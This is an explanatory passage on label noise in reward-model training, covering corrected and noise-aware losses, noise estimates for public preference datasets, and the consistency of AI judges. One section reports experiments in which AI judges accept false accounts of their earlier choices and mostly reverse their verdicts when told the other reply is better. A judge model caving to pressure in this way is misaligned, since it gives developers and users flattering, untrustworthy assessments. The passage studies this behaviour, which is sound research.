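Two other studies from 2026 report that reward models tolerate a lot of noise. One of them, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), trained a model with 8 billion parameters on labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and replaced a share of the labels with levels drawn at random. With 25% replaced, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% on the RewardBench benchmark and was unchanged at about 65% on RM-Bench. With 50% replaced, accuracy was 75.7% on RewardBench and 62.9% on RM-Bench.

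These percentages aren't much worse than Wu's, because a random level points the wrong way only three times in seven, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of the preferences. The fall of 3.9 points on RewardBench may also be partly chance. When the researchers instead moved labels by one level up or down, accuracy on that benchmark was higher with all of the labels moved (84.6%) than with 75% of them moved (80.8%). Moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into the opposite preference, which helps to explain why it did so little harm.

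The other study, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), used a large reward model in place of human raters. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences and then picked replies, which the large model scored. According to the researchers' theory, the best achievable improvement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

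In a noisy version, the researchers drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The predicted curve still fitted well. For the smallest model, it explained 95.1% of the variation in improvement, compared with 99.2% without noise. This is evidence about the curve's shape, which could stay the same even if noise made every result worse. The researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed for noise to average out.

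Their formula suggests that the loss could be small. Flipping 20% of labels at random is like dividing the number of comparisons by about 2.8. For a dataset of 300,000 comparisons, this would lower the square root of log M by only 4%.

The noise in the study by Aouad and colleagues was also of the mildest kind. It fell mostly on close pairs and left each label more likely to be right than wrong. Wu tested much harsher noise by flipping every label in the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models. The smaller one ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model.

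| Experiment | Preferences reversed | Pairs affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, random flips | 10% | All equally | Accuracy falls by 0.9 points |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, 25% random labels | About 11% | All equally | Accuracy falls by 3.9 points on one benchmark and by none on another |
| Aouad and colleagues | 33.6% | Mostly close pairs, with the right answer still more likely | Improvement still grows as predicted |
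| Wu, targeted flips | 30% | All of the closest pairs, and no others | Signal nearly destroyed |

The last two rows have similar shares of wrong labels on similar pairs, but more data would make the right answer clear in only one of them. In the other, it would add support for the wrong answer. The studies also measured different things, and a growth curve can keep its shape while accuracy falls.

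Wu found that flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins did far less damage than flipping those on the closest ones. Wu attributes this to close pairs supplying most of the learning signal. That is true of correct labels, because a label that confirms a large lead barely changes the scores. But a label that contradicts a lead of 3 changes the scores about 20 times as much as one that confirms it, so wrong labels on clear pairs should do the most harm. And if people are split on the closest pairs, flipping all of those labels should change little. The finding still needs an explanation before developers rely on it.

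### A loss that corrects for flips

If a developer knows how often labels are flipped, the training loss can correct for it. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived such a loss for Direct Preference Optimization, and it works for reward models too. Let L(A, B) be the ordinary loss when the record says that A beat B. For a flip rate ε below one half, the corrected loss is

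[(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction removes what the flipped labels are expected to add. Suppose the rater preferred A to B. With probability 1 − ε the record is right, and the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) L(A, B) − ε L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε)

With probability ε the record is flipped, and the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) L(B, A) − ε L(A, B)] / (1 − 2ε)

The average is the sum of the lines, each multiplied by its probability. In that sum, L(A, B) has the coefficient (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, which cancels the denominator. The two L(B, A) terms have coefficients +ε(1 − ε) and −ε(1 − ε), so they cancel each other. This leaves L(A, B), the loss that the true label would have given.

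For example, suppose the true label is A, A's score is 1 higher than B's, and 20% of labels are flipped. The loss from the true label is 0.31. The corrected loss is −0.02 for a correct label and 1.65 for a flipped one, so its average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, which is also about 0.31.

The drawback is more variation from label to label. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the trained policy's error that is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so keeping it constant takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, the same increase that a simple majority vote needs.

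A less obvious problem is that the corrected loss has no lower limit. L(rejected, chosen) exceeds L(chosen, rejected) by exactly the chosen reply's lead in score, so the corrected loss equals

L(chosen, rejected) − [ε / (1 − 2ε)] × lead

At a flip rate of 20%, each additional point of lead lowers the loss by at least 1/3, however large the lead already is. If the data contain many similar pairs, their flipped labels limit how far the lead grows. But a large model with one label per pair can memorise individual pairs, and then only the end of training limits the lead. The proof relies on a simpler model, whose scores depend on a limited number of features that the data cover well.

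### When the flip rate is wrong or varies

The proof also assumes that the developer knows ε. If the developer uses a rate e instead, the model learns a gap of

(1 − 2ε) / (1 − 2e) × Δ

where Δ is the true gap. With a true rate of 20% and a guess of 10%, a choice probability of 70% becomes 65%, so some of the noise remains. With a guess of 30%, 70% becomes 80%, and any probability above 83% would have to exceed 100%. The scores of such pairs then move apart without limit.

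When flip rates vary from pair to pair, correcting for the average rate makes the reward model exaggerate easy differences and understate difficult ones. Suppose raters never slip on clear pairs but reverse 40% of their answers on close ones, and the developer corrects for an average of 20%. A close pair with a true probability of 60% comes out at 53%, while a clear pair with 95% would come out at an impossible 125%. The better reply still ranks higher within each pair, but these distortions can change the order of replies when the model has to fit many pairs with a single set of scores.

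Ray Chowdhury and colleagues choose the flip rate by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. This can't fully solve the problem, because the records don't show whether an 80 to 20 split comes from real disagreement or from slips, and each needs a different correction.

### Smoothing, ignoring and weighting labels

A more common method is label smoothing, which adds the two losses instead of subtracting one:

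(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) + ε L(rejected, chosen)

This keeps the model from becoming too confident in any one label, but if flipped labels have already moved choice probabilities towards one half, it moves them further.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that largely ignores labels the model finds implausible. If P is the probability that the model gives to the chosen reply, the loss is, apart from a constant,

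−log[(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P)]

This loss adds random label flips to the Bradley–Terry model, essentially as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, but with an adjustable flip rate ε. Its average over noisy labels doesn't equal the loss on clean labels, but the correct scores still minimize that average if ε is correct.

The table shows how each method treats a single label when the developer assumes a flip rate of 20%. A push of 1 is the strongest the ordinary loss can give, and a negative push reduces the chosen reply's lead. The last column gives the probability the model learns for a pair when everyone prefers the same reply but 20% of the labels are flipped.

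| Loss | Push from a label that confirms a lead of 3 | Push from a label that contradicts it | Probability learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.95 | 80% |
| Label smoothing | −0.15 | 0.75 | 68% |
| Corrected (Ray Chowdhury and colleagues) | 0.38 | 1.29 | 100% |
| Flips in the formula (Wang and colleagues) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 100% |

Wang and colleagues compared the four losses on Anthropic's helpfulness data and on summaries of Reddit posts, using language models with 3 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. They flipped none, 20% or 40% of the labels, on top of whatever errors the data already contained. To test a reward model, they had it pick the best of 20 replies. GPT-5 then compared the pick with an ordinary reply from the same language model. For Direct Preference Optimization, GPT-5 compared replies from before and after training. These are the average win rates over both models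 and both data sets:

| Training method and loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ordinary | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Reward model, label smoothing | 76.5% | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| Reward model, corrected | 74.9% | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| Reward model, flips in the formula | 78.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Direct optimization, ordinary | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| Direct optimization, label smoothing | 73.7% | 68.0% | 59.8% |
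| Direct optimization, corrected | 84.3% | 79.5% | 75.0% |
| Direct optimization, flips in the formula | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |

Label smoothing hardly helped. The corrected loss helped reward models a little once extra labels were flipped, and it helped direct optimization a lot. The loss that ignores implausible labels did best on average at every flip rate.

Some of the corrected loss's advantage in direct optimization probably has nothing to do with noise. IPO, a related method that uses a squared loss and does not correct for flips, won 86.5% of comparisons on the summaries with the larger model and no added flips, compared with 85.9% for the corrected loss and 72.2% for the ordinary loss. The corrected loss's effect also varied between models. In another test, with two models of 8 billion parameters and no added flips, it lowered the win rate of one reward model from 68.9% to 63.6%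 and raised that of the other from 54.3% to 63.9%.

Wang and colleagues argue that their loss is safe even when the developer overestimates the flip rate or the rate varies by pair, as long as the assumed rate is at least as high as the true rate for every pair. But their proof assumes that one reply in each pair is certainly better. If people are genuinely split 70 to 30 and nobody mislabels their preference, assuming a flip rate of 20% makes the model learn a split of 83 to 17. Assuming 40% makes it treat any split wider than 60 to 40 as unanimous. The model still ranks the better reply higher, but its scores no longer show which preferences are weak.

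Another approach is to give some labels less weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how reliable each rater is, infer the most likely true label, and give more weight to pairs on which raters agree. They report that this outperforms widely used methods on alignment benchmarks. The method needs several labels per pair, which most data sets lack, and it can favour the tastes of the raters who answer most consistently.

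Developers who have only one label per item can check it against the labels of similar items. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, discard labels that contradict those of replies with similar meaning. In their test, each reply was labelled good or bad rather than compared with another reply, and they flipped 20% of the training labels. On one data set, their method cut the squared error in the model's predictions from 0.083 to 0.063, while a standard correction to the loss cut it only to 0.080. The method fails if the errors follow a pattern, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, because wrong labels then agree with one another.

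### How noisy are public data sets?

All of these methods work better with a good estimate of the noise, and published estimates differ enormously. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. They divided the number of flagged labels by the total:

| Data set | Who supplied the labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
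| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The 39% figure can't be the rate of random flips in Anthropic's comparisons. If it were, no model could match more than 61% of the labels in a fair test, but Wu's smaller reward model matched about 67%.

The method probably explains the discrepancy. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 items in this data set, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they seem to have labelled each reply separately as good or bad. A reply can win a comparison because the other reply is terrible, and a program that checks it alone may well flag the label "good" as a mistake. The three data sets with low figures contain ratings or severity levels for single replies, so they don't have this problem.

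A low figure doesn't prove the labels are right, either, because if errors follow a pattern, a model can learn to predict them and Cleanlab won't flag them. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people discovered only by inspecting the data, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples.

For simulated robots, researchers can compare human labels with the reward that defines the task. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that labels contradict this reward in 60% of comparisons in one pen-handling data set and 55% in another. The paper calls this exceptionally noisy, but random labels would contradict the reward only about half the time, so random errors can't easily explain a rate of 60% over many comparisons. The raters may have judged something the reward doesn't measure, such as how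 natural the movement looked. In that case, correcting for flips wouldn't help, because the corrected loss requires a flip rate below 50%.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

Tests of repeat agreement suggest that Lambert's rule of thumb that AI labels contain little noise doesn't hold for every AI judge. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge the same material three times with the same instructions and settings. One task was to decide which of two chatbots had done better in a conversation, or to declare a tie. Qwen3-32B, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of cases, so any two of its runs matched at most 74% of the time on average. That isn't much better than the 68% repeat agreement of the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, although the tasks differed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect,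 the three judges' self-agreement ranged from 0.27 to 0.56.

Much of this variation comes from sampling, the random element in how a language model picks its words. Developers can switch it off, but that doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a summary is consistent with its source:

| Judge | One run | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
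|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Majority voting works better than switching off sampling, but it adds only one to three points. If Qwen3-32B's errors were independent from run to run, a majority of three would be right about 89% of the time. Most of its errors must therefore persist across runs.

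Wu tested whether AI judges would stand by their choices. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data and explained their choices. Wu then thanked the model for preferring the reply it had rejected and asked it to say more. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. People missed 91% of swaps in Wu's similar experiment, but the comparison is unfair to people because the models still had their earlier answers in the conversation.

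Wu then had the models give only their choice in the first step, without an explanation. Four of the fifteen accepted the mistake significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. These four had apparently been detecting the mistake by comparing it with their own written explanations. Six models still detected nearly every mistake.

Open disagreement had a much stronger effect. When the message described the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91% across the thirteen models for which this test worked as intended. This matters if the judge can see what a user or developer thinks of the replies, but less so for routine labelling, where a developer asks once and records the answer before anyone can object.

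*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) reports that a judge's verdict also depends on what else it has to check. Six models judged whether AI replies in 500 scenarios broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published rules for its models, considering the rules both separately and all at once. In one scenario, an AI reply told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

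Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent when its verdict on a whole set of rules differs from what its verdicts on the individual rules imply. Judges were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules, depending on the judge, and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

Some of this increase would occur even if seeing more rules had no effect on how judges interpret each one. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of separate checks, at least one false alarm will occur in 4% of scenarios with two rules but in 68% with 57. The results for individual rules are stronger evidence. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of rules had a significantly different violation rate when the judge saw the full set, and almost all of these changes were towards leniency. The largest changes often involved style rules, such as being concise, but judges also became more lenient about staying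 within an agreed scope of action and preventing imminent harm. Liao and colleagues describe another case on the project's website, in which the AI reply urged a slightly drunk passenger to take over from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this encouraged illegal behaviour when it saw only the relevant rule, but not when it saw all of them.

This directional framing effect could lead to different standards in training and evaluation. Developers who use written rules often train on verdicts about one rule at a time, and someone who later checks the model against all the rules together may judge it more leniently without realising it.

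Making the judge give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict reduced inconsistency for three of the six models but increased it for two. Rewriting the rules and training the judge both worked better. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B to make its verdicts on the full set of rules match its verdicts on each rule separately. They say training in the opposite direction would be equally valid. Either would make the judge consistent, but the developer still has to decide which reading of the rules is right.
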